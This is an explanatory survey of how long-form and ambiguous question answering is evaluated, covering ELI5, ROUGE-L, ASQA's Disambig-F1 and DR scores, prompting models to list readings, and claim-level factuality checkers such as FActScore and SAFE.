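A sentence or two can give both dates for the first *Harry Potter* film and explain which is which, and a paragraph can cover more readings. But exact match can't score a paragraph, because different writers would word the same answer differently. For several years, researchers had no good rule for deciding whether a long-form answer was correct.

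### Explanations from Reddit

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) contains 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things such as how jellyfish function without brains. The reference for each question is the forum answer with the most votes, and these answers average about 130 words. Each question comes with web pages, so the test is open-book. Fan and colleagues acknowledged that each reference was only one of several valid ways to answer. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has no fixed list of facts that a good answer must include.

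They scored the answers with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures originally meant for summaries. The most important version for long answers is ROUGE-L. Lin's *ROUGE* bases it on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. With equal weight on precision and recall, ROUGE-L has the same formula as token-level F1, except that only the words in the LCS count as shared.

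In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three of its four words with it in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" in order, but still scores 0.5 even though it reverses who killed whom.

### A leaderboard that copied questions could climb

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) present the system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard and report that its top ranking meant little. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100, on the validation questions.

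| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| An answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an open-book system | 16.1 |
| BART with passages from DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

When answers were scored by the words they shared with reference answers, copying the question five times scored higher than two real systems. Krishna and colleagues' system scored higher than the human answers, but people preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%. Good answers to an open-ended question have so few words in common with one another that a high score mostly reflects length and familiar phrasing.

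Repeated questions were a second problem. Fan and colleagues had used a measure of word similarity to keep near-duplicates out of the test, but it missed many paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each and had three people compare them. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, compared with roughly one third in NQ-open.

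The system also barely used the documents it retrieved. When the researchers replaced them with random Wikipedia paragraphs, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. ROUGE-L may have been too crude to detect a difference, but human judges showed only a slight preference too, choosing the answers based on relevant documents in 40% of comparisons and those based on random ones in 33%. Their judgments were also limited, because the judges, mostly computer science students, often didn't know the subject and spent about two minutes on each pair.

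### A paragraph that must answer several questions

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, defined correctness for long answers by returning to factual questions. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ, whose workers had already listed each question's readings with a short answer to each. Under their rule, a good long answer lets a reader answer every disambiguated question on the list. The writer can choose any wording that includes the facts needed to do so.

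ASQA (Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous) has 6,316 questions. Stelmakh and colleagues started with 7,207 and dropped 417 that had more than six readings, since a coherent paragraph could hardly cover so many. They dropped another 474 because their annotators doubted the lists of readings.

A bare list may not satisfy the person asking. Charles X and Louis-Philippe both ruled France in 1830, but the AmbigNQ list leaves out the revolution that replaced one with the other. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore trained 27 annotators to write a paragraph that included every short answer, explained why there was more than one and drew any extra information from Wikipedia. The paragraphs average 65 words. Two annotators answered each development and test question, and their paragraphs had an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 with each other, compared with 16.9 for human answers in ELI5. The agreement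 is high partly because both annotators worked from the same list.

Stelmakh and colleagues score a model's answer in several ways. STR-EM (string exact match) is the share of readings whose short answer appears word for word in the long answer. It is easy to calculate but ignores context. For example, one question is when "under God" was added to the American Pledge of Allegiance. T5's answer gave 14 June 1954 as the date of the latest change to the wording but didn't mention "under God". That date is the short answer to two of the question's five readings, so the paragraph gets an STR-EM score of 0.4 even though it doesn't answer the question.

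Disambig-F1 is stricter. A reading-comprehension model (RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on a version of SQuAD) receives the long answer as its passage and has to answer each disambiguated question from it. A program then compares each reply with the reference short answer using word-counting F1. For a question with n readings, the score is:

Disambig-F1 = (F1 for reading 1 + … + F1 for reading n) / n

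The result for the whole test is the average over all questions. Both measures capture only recall: they reward an answer for the readings it covers and deduct nothing directly for what else it contains. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore combine Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, which drops when an answer is padded. For ROUGE-L they compare the answer with both human paragraphs and keep the higher score. The combined measure, DR (disambiguation-ROUGE), is the geometric mean of the two:

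DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

If either part is zero, so is DR, which means that a model can't do well by maximising one and neglecting the other.

### Who directed *Scarface*?

Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film *Scarface*, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake. Suppose the list for "Who directed *Scarface*?" contains these two readings, and an answer has a ROUGE-L of 0.40. If the answer names only De Palma, it answers at most one of the two disambiguated questions, so Disambig-F1 is at most 0.5 and DR is at most √(0.5 × 0.40) = 0.45. If it names both directors with their films, Disambig-F1 can reach 1 and DR can reach √(1 × 0.40) = 0.63. Because DR takes a square root, leaving out half of the readings lowers the maximum DR by less than a third.

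Suppose the complete answer and the human paragraph each have 60 words and share 24 of them in order, which gives the ROUGE-L of 0.40. The model then adds a 12-word sentence about a 1996 remake that doesn't exist. If none of the new words lengthens the shared sequence, precision falls from 24/60 to 24/72 and ROUGE-L falls to 0.36. The two recall measures stay the same unless the added sentence changes the reading-comprehension model's answers.

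| Answer | STR-EM | Highest Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | Highest DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Hawks and De Palma | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Both, plus a film that doesn't exist | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Both, plus a valid reading missing from the list | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The last row adds a true sentence to the answer. Some filmographies credit Richard Rosson as co-director of the 1932 film, so "who directed" could reasonably include him. If the list leaves him out, a 12-word sentence about him lowers the score by exactly the same amount as the invented remake. DR penalises both for their length and does not distinguish a fabrication from a reading that the AmbigNQ workers missed. The penalty for the fabrication, 0.03, is also very small for a claim that would mislead the person asking.

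### T5, and people with and without the list

Stelmakh and colleagues tested the 770-million-parameter T5 after fine-tuning it on ASQA. The table gives scores on the development questions, multiplied by 100.

| Source of the answers | Average words | ROUGE-L | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated eight times | 72 | 15.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| T5, closed-book | 63 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
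| The top retrieved passage, unedited | 197 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 72 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| People without the list | 74 | 45.8 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| People with the list | 65 | 49.4 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 |

Repeating the question, which had worked well on ELI5, now scored close to zero. ROUGE-L was still misleading by itself. It ranked closed-book T5 above the unedited passage because T5 had learned to write in the style of the human paragraphs, but T5 lacked the facts to put in them, and its Disambig-F1 was less than a third of the passage's.

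The 77.4 in the bottom row is best read as a check on the scoring. It doesn't measure how well people can answer ambiguous questions, because these annotators had been given the readings and the short answers. Their paragraphs contained 98.4% of the short answers, so most of the shortfall from 100 must come from the reading-comprehension model, which can pick the wrong name when a paragraph contains several.

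The people without the list got only the ambiguous question and had to search for its readings themselves. Their paragraphs contained about half of the listed answers. They may have overlooked the rest, judged some readings too far-fetched to mention, or included valid ones that the list lacks, and the score is the same in each case. Stelmakh and colleagues also had not trained these people for the task and had them answer only 200 questions.

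T5's closed-book score of 7.4 has the same weakness as a measure of knowledge, since T5 may have stored facts that didn't appear in its answers. These scores are also dated, because T5 is tiny by current standards.

### How well the scores match human judgment

To check their measures, Stelmakh and colleagues took 45 development questions and themselves judged answers from six sources (four systems and the two groups of people), without knowing where each answer came from. They counted how many disambiguated questions each answer resolved, and chose the better answer in each of three pairs per question.

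Disambig-F1 correlated at 0.99 with the human count of resolved questions. The correlation with the judges' overall preference was 0.82 for ROUGE-L, 0.93 for Disambig-F1 and 0.95 for DR, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. They compare averages for the six sources, so each rests on six points, and the two groups of people did far better than any system. Such a gap produces a high correlation even if the measure orders the systems badly. Among the three systems that used Wikipedia, it did:

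| System | DR | Share of points in human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with five passages | 33.7 | 36.7% |
| T5 with one passage | 29.2 | 41.1% |
| The top retrieved passage, unedited | 28.1 | 37.8% |

T5 with five passages ranked first on DR but last in the human judgments. Those judgments covered only 45 questions, so the differences between systems could easily be chance, and the disagreement doesn't show that DR is wrong. The study supports using DR to distinguish closed-book T5 from a system with documents, or a system from a careful person, but it provides no evidence that DR can rank two similar models.

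Disambig-F1 is also better for comparing answers than for estimating how many readings they cover. The judges found that paragraphs written by people with the list answered 94.3% of the disambiguated questions, while the program scored such paragraphs at 77.4 on the full development set.

### Larger models and longer answers

In *Model Analysis & Evaluation for Ambiguous Question Answering*, Papakostas and Papadopoulou (2023) repeated the ASQA experiment with smaller models. In the closed-book setting, Disambig-F1 was 2.8 for BART with 140 million parameters, 2.7 for T5 with 220 million and 4.5 for BART with 400 million. They conclude that larger models give better answers. The two BART results support this, but the middle-sized T5 did no better than the smallest model, and they trained each model only once. Others have since tested the much larger PaLM on ASQA.

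Papakostas and Papadopoulou also repeated the test with random documents. The larger BART's Disambig-F1 fell from 20.8 with three relevant passages to 2.2 with three random ones, and its ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 24.3. On ELI5, the same swap had made almost no difference. The contrast with ELI5 therefore comes at least partly from the questions. An answer about who ruled France needs particular facts, and a model that has neither stored nor retrieved them can't make up for their absence with plausible prose.

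The results show why a recall measure needs a second measure to balance it. Joining the top five passages from DPR produced a 517-word "answer" with an STR-EM of 50.8, almost as high as for the people who had searched for themselves. But its ROUGE-L was only 16.4, which lowered its DR to 20.5, below the 23.5 for the top passage alone.

In head-to-head comparisons with two judges per pair, human preferences broadly agreed with the automatic scores. This is only modest support for the scores, because the judges were volunteer fellow students and the pairs covered only a few systems.

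Papakostas and Papadopoulou are more critical of the lists. They find some of the ambiguity pedantic. For example, a question about "this year's" Daytona 500 car race has a separate answer for each of several years. Other references are too specific. One question asks when the character Callie comes into *Grey's Anatomy*, and its four readings require the exact date or episode of her first appearance and of her first appearance as a regular. BART wrote that she arrived in season two and received star billing in season three. That would satisfy most viewers, but it matches none of the four references.

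### Counting every answer

A newer test counts wrong answers as well as missing ones. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,600 questions generated from Wikidata, each with a set of answers. Half of the questions contain a name that several things share. One asks which films the cast members of *City of God* have directed, and there are two films of that name, from 2002 and 2011. A program follows the same steps through the database for each film and collects the answers. Because the set is meant to be complete, Ji and colleagues can calculate precision (the share of a model's answers that are correct), recall (the share of correct answers that the model gives) and exact match, which here requires the model's answers to be identical to the set.

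All the models could search Wikipedia, so this is an open-book test and its scores do not measure parametric knowledge. The best model was GPT-5, from 2025:

| Questions | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an ambiguous name | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| With an ambiguous name | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Nearly everything GPT-5 listed was correct, but it left out about half of the answers when a name was ambiguous. Harder reasoning probably doesn't explain the lower recall, since the questions without an ambiguous name took more steps on average (4.3 against 3.7). Exact match makes the results look worse than they are because it requires every answer. The ambiguous questions have about ten answers each, and a model with an independent 80% chance of finding each of ten would find them all only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

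In 71% of GPT-5's failures, the documents it retrieved lacked some of the answers or left out a reading. When Ji and colleagues had it work out the question's possible meanings before searching, recall on the ambiguous questions rose by 0.13.

Precision improves on ASQA's measures because an invented film now counts as an error, but so does a genuine film that is missing from Wikidata. Three people checked a sample of the questions and judged about 91% correct in both halves of the test. For the ambiguous questions, they checked only whether the name referred to the listed things, not whether the answers were right.

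### Scoring the reading that an answer states

Like SimpleQA's grades, ASQA's recall measures give an answer little or no credit for stating which reading it follows. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues made the stated reading part of the score in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (October 2026). They tested 11 models on questions about Indian mutual funds, whose rules define the possible readings exactly. Every fund comes in a Direct and a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year in the Direct plan and 13.97% in the Regular plan. A question about "the returns" of the fund leaves unclear which figure the investor needs.

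A program calculated the correct figure for every reading from public price records. Two language models then extracted the main figure from each answer, along with the plan it named and any remark that the question left something open. The program took the plan from the answer's label instead of guessing it from the number, because the two plans' returns can be very close. When a question didn't specify the plan, Yadav and colleagues counted an answer as silent if it gave a figure without naming a plan, even if the figure was correct for one of them. They applied the same rule to questions that didn't say whether the person had invested all at once or in monthly payments.

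The table applies this idea to *Scarface* and compares it with STR-EM.

| Answer | STR-EM | By the stated reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Brian De Palma" | 0.5 | Silent |
| "Brian De Palma directed the 1983 film" | 0.5 | Correct |
| "Howard Hawks directed the 1983 film" | 0.5 | Wrong |

STR-EM gives these answers the same score, since each contains one of the two names. Disambig-F1 should score the third lower, but it would probably not distinguish between the first two.

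The two extracting models agreed on 713 answers that gave a figure. Of these, 149 were silent, and five of the 11 models produced 140 of the silent answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. These two also did the extracting, so they might have favoured their own answers, but a check of 100 answers found no sign of this. The 713 exclude some answers by Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol on which the two extractors disagreed. If all of those were silent, the rates could be as high as 10% for Claude and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

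An ordinary model grader often fails to detect when an answer picks one reading of a question without saying so. In a related experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol graded answers to vague questions without being told which reading the user meant. It had the data behind each answer and a description of what each field measured, yet it accepted 42 of the 52 answers that had picked a reading without saying so. Yadav and colleagues point out that such an answer responds to the question as asked. They suggest telling the grader to require that answers state their reading, or giving it a reference answer for each reading, but they tested neither.

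The models in the fund study had the figures in a table or could fetch them with tools, so the results show how they handle ambiguity, not what they can recall. The same scoring could work closed-book, but only with a reference for every reading a model might state. A fund has a limited number of plans and ways to invest, but an answer about *Scarface* may mention a version or co-director missing from the list, which someone then has to check separately.

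## Prompting a model to list the readings before it answers

You can't tell from a low score on ASQA where a model went wrong. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into three steps: finding the readings of a question, recalling an answer to each, and writing a paragraph that includes them all. A model can fail at any of these. Asked who directed *Scarface*, it may find only the 1983 film. It may find both films but not recall that Howard Hawks directed the earlier one. Or it may recall both directors but name only De Palma in its paragraph. In all three cases, the paragraph correctly answers the question only for the 1983 film.

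Amplayo and colleagues designed a prompt that makes a model write down the readings before it answers. They tested it closed-book, mainly on PaLM with 540 billion parameters.

### How the prompt works

The prompt contains five worked examples from a pool of 100. Amplayo and colleagues built the pool by labelling questions from ASQA's training set, 20 of each of five kinds.

| Kind | Question | Readings and answers |
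|---|---|---|
| Conditional | When movies started being made in color | Any type of color (1902); three-strip Technicolor (1935) |
| Set-valued | What the neighboring countries of South Korea are | To the north (North Korea); to the south (Japan) |
| Time-dependent | Where the Indian Independence League was formed in 1942 | In March (Tokyo); in June (Bangkok) |
| Underspecified reference | When *Bat Out of Hell* came out | The album (1977); the TV series (1966) |
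| Underspecified type | Who the mayor is in *Horton Hears a Who* | The actor (Steve Carell); the character (Ned McDodd) |

For each new question, a program picks the five most similar examples and puts the closest match right before the new question. It measures similarity with BERTScore, which uses a model like BERT to compare the meanings of two texts. Each example consists of a question, an intermediate step and a finished paragraph, so the prompted model writes an intermediate step for the new question too.

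The researchers tried three forms of this step. For "When did movies start being made in color?", they look like this:

| Form | Intermediate step |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The answer depends on whether "in color" means any type of color or three-strip Technicolor. |
| Question-answer pairs | When did someone first make a film in any type of color? 1 September 1902. When did the first feature film entirely in three-strip Technicolor come out? 13 June 1935. |
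| Facet-answer pairs | Any type of color: 1 September 1902. Three-strip Technicolor: 13 June 1935. |

The explanation only identifies the readings. The other two forms also make the model recall the answers, so it then only has to write the final paragraph.

### What the listing added

The table gives PaLM's scores on ASQA's development questions, with two fine-tuned T5 models for comparison. Disambig-F1 reflects how many of the listed readings a paragraph answers, and DR is the geometric mean of Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L.

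| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, random examples | 31.1 | 18.6 | 24.0 |
| PaLM, examples of different kinds of ambiguity | 31.3 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| PaLM, similar examples | 33.2 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| PaLM, similar examples with explanations | 33.6 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| PaLM, similar examples with question-answer pairs | 32.3 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| PaLM, similar examples with facet-answer pairs | 34.5 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
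| T5, 770 million, closed-book | 31.0 | 7.4 | 15.1 |
| T5, 770 million, with five passages | 39.2 | 26.4 | 32.1 |

The full method raised PaLM's Disambig-F1 from 18.6 to 25.3, but only about a third of that gain came from the intermediate step. Better examples alone raised the score to almost 23. Adding explanations raised it by one more point, and listing the answers as well raised it by another 1.4.

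The choice of examples in the prompt may matter as much as the listing step. When the pool held only five examples, every question came with the same five, and Disambig-F1 was 22.1 even with facet-answer pairs. It was 25.1 in another run that used facet-answer pairs but did not select examples by similarity. This three-point difference is larger than the effect of the listing step. Selecting by similarity from the full pool barely changed Disambig-F1 (25.3, compared with 25.1), but it made the paragraphs longer and raised ROUGE-L by two points.

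PaLM's Disambig-F1 came close to that of T5 with five passages, which is impressive for a model with no documents. But PaLM has about 700 times as many parameters as this T5, so the result is better evidence of how much a very large model stores than of whether retrieval is useful.

The T5 results also show why scores should be compared only within one table. Stelmakh and colleagues published the same Disambig-F1 for these two T5 models but higher ROUGE-L scores, 33.5 and 43.0 instead of 31.0 and 39.2, probably because the two papers calculated ROUGE-L differently. This also changes DR. T5 with a single passage has a DR of 27.9 in one paper and 29.2 in the other, so PaLM's 29.6 is ahead by either 1.7 points or 0.4.

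### Smaller models and other families

Amplayo and colleagues repeated the test on other models. Each cell gives the score with random examples, then the score with the facet-answer method.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 21.1 → 29.6 | 9.2 → 10.0 | 14.0 → 17.2 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 28.7 → 32.4 | 14.5 → 18.0 | 20.4 → 24.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 31.1 → 34.5 | 18.6 → 25.3 | 24.0 → 29.6 |
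| GPT-3, 175 billion | 12.9 → 30.0 | 7.7 → 17.1 | 10.0 → 22.6 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 31.8 → 31.6 | 25.0 → 23.4 | 28.2 → 27.2 |

Disambig-F1 improved more for larger PaLM models. This is consistent with small models lacking the facts to put in their lists, though they may also be worse at finding the readings. The smallest model's DR rose by 3.2 points, almost entirely because its paragraphs were more similar to the references.

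GPT-3 improved the most, but with random examples it had given no answer to at least half of the questions. InstructGPT got slightly worse. With random examples it already scored 25.0, about as much as PaLM with the full method. Its training to follow instructions may already have made it cover several readings by default, which would leave the prompt little to add. Amplayo and colleagues also warn that they don't know what its training data contained, so the data may have included long-form question sets.

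The method also helped on AQuAMuSe, a set of Google queries that have no short answer, such as where the term "shooting brake" comes from. The reference answers are Wikipedia passages. A program turns each reference into questions and checks whether a reading-comprehension model can answer them from the tested model's text. PaLM scored 10.3 with random examples, 12.5 with facet-answer pairs and 13.2 when the pool also included the ASQA examples. A closed-book T5 scored 5.6 and an open-book T5 scored 19.8. The open-book systems had an unusual advantage because nearly all the words in the references come from the web pages supplied with the questions.

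### Giving PaLM the expected readings

In the study's most informative experiment, Amplayo and colleagues put ASQA's own disambiguated questions into the prompt, so PaLM no longer had to find the readings but still had to recall the answers to the test questions. In their worked example, the question is who sang "It's a Long Way to the Top", and the prompt adds two questions, one asking for the band and one for the lead vocalist. PaLM's DR rose from 29.6 to 38.4, a bigger gain than all the other changes to the prompt had produced together.

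The paper reports only DR for this run, but Disambig-F1 must have risen a lot. If ROUGE-L had stayed at 34.5, Disambig-F1 would have been 42.7 (38.4² / 34.5). Even if ROUGE-L had risen to 39.2, the highest value in the paper's ASQA results, Disambig-F1 would have been 37.6. PaLM could therefore state many of the expected answers that it had left out of its ordinary paragraphs, which means that its parameters often held the missing facts.

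Some of those omissions happened because PaLM followed different readings from the ones on the list. One ASQA question is "What do you call animals live in water?" The reference distinguishes aquatic animals, which live in any water, from marine animals, which live in salt water. PaLM instead divided aquatic animals by how they breathe, into fish (gills), marine mammals (lungs) and amphibians (both). PaLM's answer had a ROUGE-L of 20, compared with 45 for a T5 answer that followed the reference. The similar examples in the prompt can cause such mismatches, since they may illustrate a plausible kind of ambiguity other than the one ASQA's annotators had in mind.

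PaLM's answer is not fully correct, though Amplayo and colleagues call it different "yet also correct". Sea turtles have lungs and are not mammals, crabs have gills and are not fish, and most amphibians lose their gills as they grow up. The example shows that a model can lose points for dividing up a question differently, but this answer also deserved to lose some for its factual errors.

Training on ASQA does not seem to teach a model which readings to expect. The researchers also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a short string of numbers to put in front of the input. With all 4,353 training questions, PaLM reached a DR of 32.1, only 2.5 points above the best prompt, whereas giving it the disambiguated questions added 8.8 points. Thousands of examples should have helped more if the annotators had followed a consistent rule, so their lists of readings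 probably depend too much on what each worker happened to find. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found readings in AmbigNQ that were not plausible at all, and dropped every question on which Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the human label.

Models also favour certain kinds of readings. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 to sort ten models' explanations of why questions were ambiguous. Nearly all the models pointed to several things sharing a name more often than people did. They less often pointed to the scope of the question, such as whether "where" in a question about the First World War means a continent or a single battle. A model's own list of readings will therefore tend to differ from a human one.

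### What else the hint could have done

PaLM may have lost fewer than 8.8 points to ambiguity alone, because a disambiguated question can contain clues to the answer as well as select a reading. The same is true of the questions that Huang and colleagues had models rewrite. "Three-strip Technicolor" is a much better cue for 1935 than "in color", and a model that has stored the date may recall it only when it sees the name. Gekhman and colleagues found that related facts in a model's thinking help it recall an answer, and details in a question could help in the same way.

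The hint may have helped with the scoring too. The reading-comprehension model that calculates Disambig-F1 receives the same disambiguated questions that were in PaLM's prompt. If PaLM repeats their wording in its paragraph, that model can find the right answer more easily. A cleaner test would have named only the kind of distinction, for example "by colour process". Asking PaLM each disambiguated question separately would have shown which facts it could recall.

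A later experiment has the same problem in a stronger form. In *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024) asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions from AmbigNQ and scored how similar its answers were in meaning to the reference answers, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.759 for the original questions and 0.858 for versions that people had disambiguated. When GPT-4o wrote its own clarifying context, the average was 0.789, less than a third of the gain from human disambiguation. But the researchers describe 879 of the questions as having one factual answer. If that is right, most of the gain can't have come from resolving ambiguity, and it most likely came from the extra detail in the rewritten questions.

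### Newer models without documents

PaLM and InstructGPT are long out of date. In *MARCH*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran three newer models on ASQA, first closed-book and then with search. They also built CLARION, a system in which the model writes out the readings of a question and then searches for each one separately. The table gives Disambig-F1 scores.

| Model | Closed-book | One search with the original question | CLARION without writing out the readings | CLARION |
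|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 36.6 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 48.0 |

All three scored about ten points higher closed-book than PaLM did with its best prompt. Part of this is surely progress, but the scoring may also differ. Qwen3's closed-book paragraphs contained 71% of the short answers word for word, compared with 52% for the people in the original ASQA study who had searched for the readings themselves. Yet Qwen3's Disambig-F1 was lower than theirs (36.6 against 39.0). Such a large mismatch between the two measures suggests that the new scores aren't on the same scale as the old ones.

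Writing out the readings still helped these models, by almost eight points for Qwen3 and about two for the others. The models were using search, and a list of readings also improves the search queries, so the gain could be smaller in closed-book answering.

Small models can do badly even when a question is clear. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) prompted the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to list up to five readings of each question, with an answer for each reading. Its closed-book F1 on AmbigNQ was 6.3 for ambiguous questions and 9.7 for clear ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for covering the reference answers raised these scores to 13.6 and 16.5. Because the model did almost as badly on clear questions, ambiguity can't be its main difficulty. Saparina and Lapata point out that a model could find every valid reading and still score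 poorly if it lacks the facts.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) separates the two problems better, because a simulated user can correct a wrong reading. It reports that models usually tried to answer at once and often assumed the wrong reading, which the user then corrected. Even with this help, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, both open, were only about half as accurate on AmbigNQ as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Once the user has explained what they meant, a wrong answer is stronger evidence that the model lacks a fact or can't recall it.

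### Whether thinking makes the list unnecessary

A model that thinks before it answers could list the readings without a special prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* showed that thinking helps with recall, and a prompt can help a little more. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by just over one point, even though the model already thinks by default.

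There is less evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps a model find the readings. Park and colleagues tested it on a new set of ambiguous questions that require several facts to answer. One question asks for the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the Mustang, which could be a Ford truck or a part for a Fender guitar. When the models answered without documents, reasoning raised Disambig-F1 from 18.7 to 22.1 for DeepSeek and from 21.2 to 22.3 for Qwen3, but lowered it from 20.1 to 17.5 for Gemini. All three scores should have risen if reasoning reliably helped models find the second reading.

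Saparina and Lapata's other experiments test the search for readings separately from the recall of facts, because the model receives a text or a description of a database with each question. On ambiguous questions about a text, the small Qwen3 gave all the reference answers 10.6% of the time when the prompt asked for a single answer. Asking for several answers without any reasoning raised this only to 14.6%, while asking the model to reason about possible readings before giving several answers raised it to 35.8%.

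More reasoning had a smaller effect on a stronger model. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the listing prompt and 131 ambiguous requests for database queries. It covered every reading in 8.4% of cases at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high effort, while the share of its queries that were correct fell from 53% to 46%. The small Qwen3 covered every reading in 74.1% of cases after training on similar requests. That training may have taught it which distinctions count in this dataset, much as the hint did for PaLM. But on a second set of database questions that it had not trained on, the share of cases where it covered every reading also rose, from 9.3% to 49.1%.

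Listing every reading is not always the best response anyway, since it makes the answer longer. Berant and colleagues put a price on this by giving a model the following reward:

reward = accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt gives the values of α and β. Suppose adding a second reading takes 12 words and raises the expected accuracy by 30 points. The longer answer is then worth giving if the penalty per word is less than 2.5 points. In closed-book tests on AmbigNQ, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters did not adapt its choice between guessing, listing and asking to the stated penalties with prompting alone, even when it was told to reason about which action would earn the most points. It learned to do so only after training on simulated conversations with different penalties.

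## Checking a long answer claim by claim

ASQA's recall-based measures need a list of expected answers, and they give no credit for a true statement that is missing from it. A program can check an answer without such a list by splitting it into single claims, looking up each one in a trusted source and reporting the share that the source supports. The test is still closed-book if the model writes from its parameters and only the checker searches.

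### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this method on biographies, which contain many specific facts and few opinions. They asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each text into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators compared every fact with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score for one biography is:

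FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, both closed-book. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, and counting each of those as zero would lower its score to 50.0%.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, much as short-answer accuracy falls for rare facts. All three systems also made more errors later in the text. Min and colleagues suggest this is because common facts such as nationality tend to come first, and because early errors lead to later ones. A short-answer test would miss errors caused by earlier ones in the same text.

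Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic checker. It retrieves Wikipedia passages about each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. The passages are essential, because when ChatGPT judged the facts without them, it gave InstructGPT a score of 82.1%, almost twice the score from human checkers.

With passages, the best automatic version for each system came within two points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three systems. The version that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT gave PerplexityAI a score about ten points too low, so Min and colleagues recommend trying two versions on any new model.

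### SAFE and F1@K

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing very little. In 2024, a team led by Jerry Wei introduced a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and a score that also rewards length. They tested models on LongFact, which has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *IUQ* (2026).

SAFE has a language model split an answer into facts and rewrite each one so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The model then discards facts that are irrelevant to the question, runs Google searches for the rest and judges whether the results support them.

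The score, F1@K, combines precision with a simple form of recall. K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall:

precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = supported claims / K, or 1 if there are more than K

F1@K combines the two with the same formula as token-level F1.

Suppose an answer contains 30 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Precision is 30/40 = 0.75, recall is 30/64 = 0.47, and F1@K is 0.58. The same answer would score 0.86 if K were 20 and 0.28 if K were 178. The choice of K also affects real models' scores. *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-4 Turbo's score as 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

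Like SimpleQA's F-score, F1@K rewards guessing. In the example with K at 64, a model would raise its expected score by adding any claim with more than a 29% chance of being supported.

### Newer checkers and their errors

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracts claims not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also splits sentences too finely, so one fact can count several times. From one sentence about Longwood House, it produced separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

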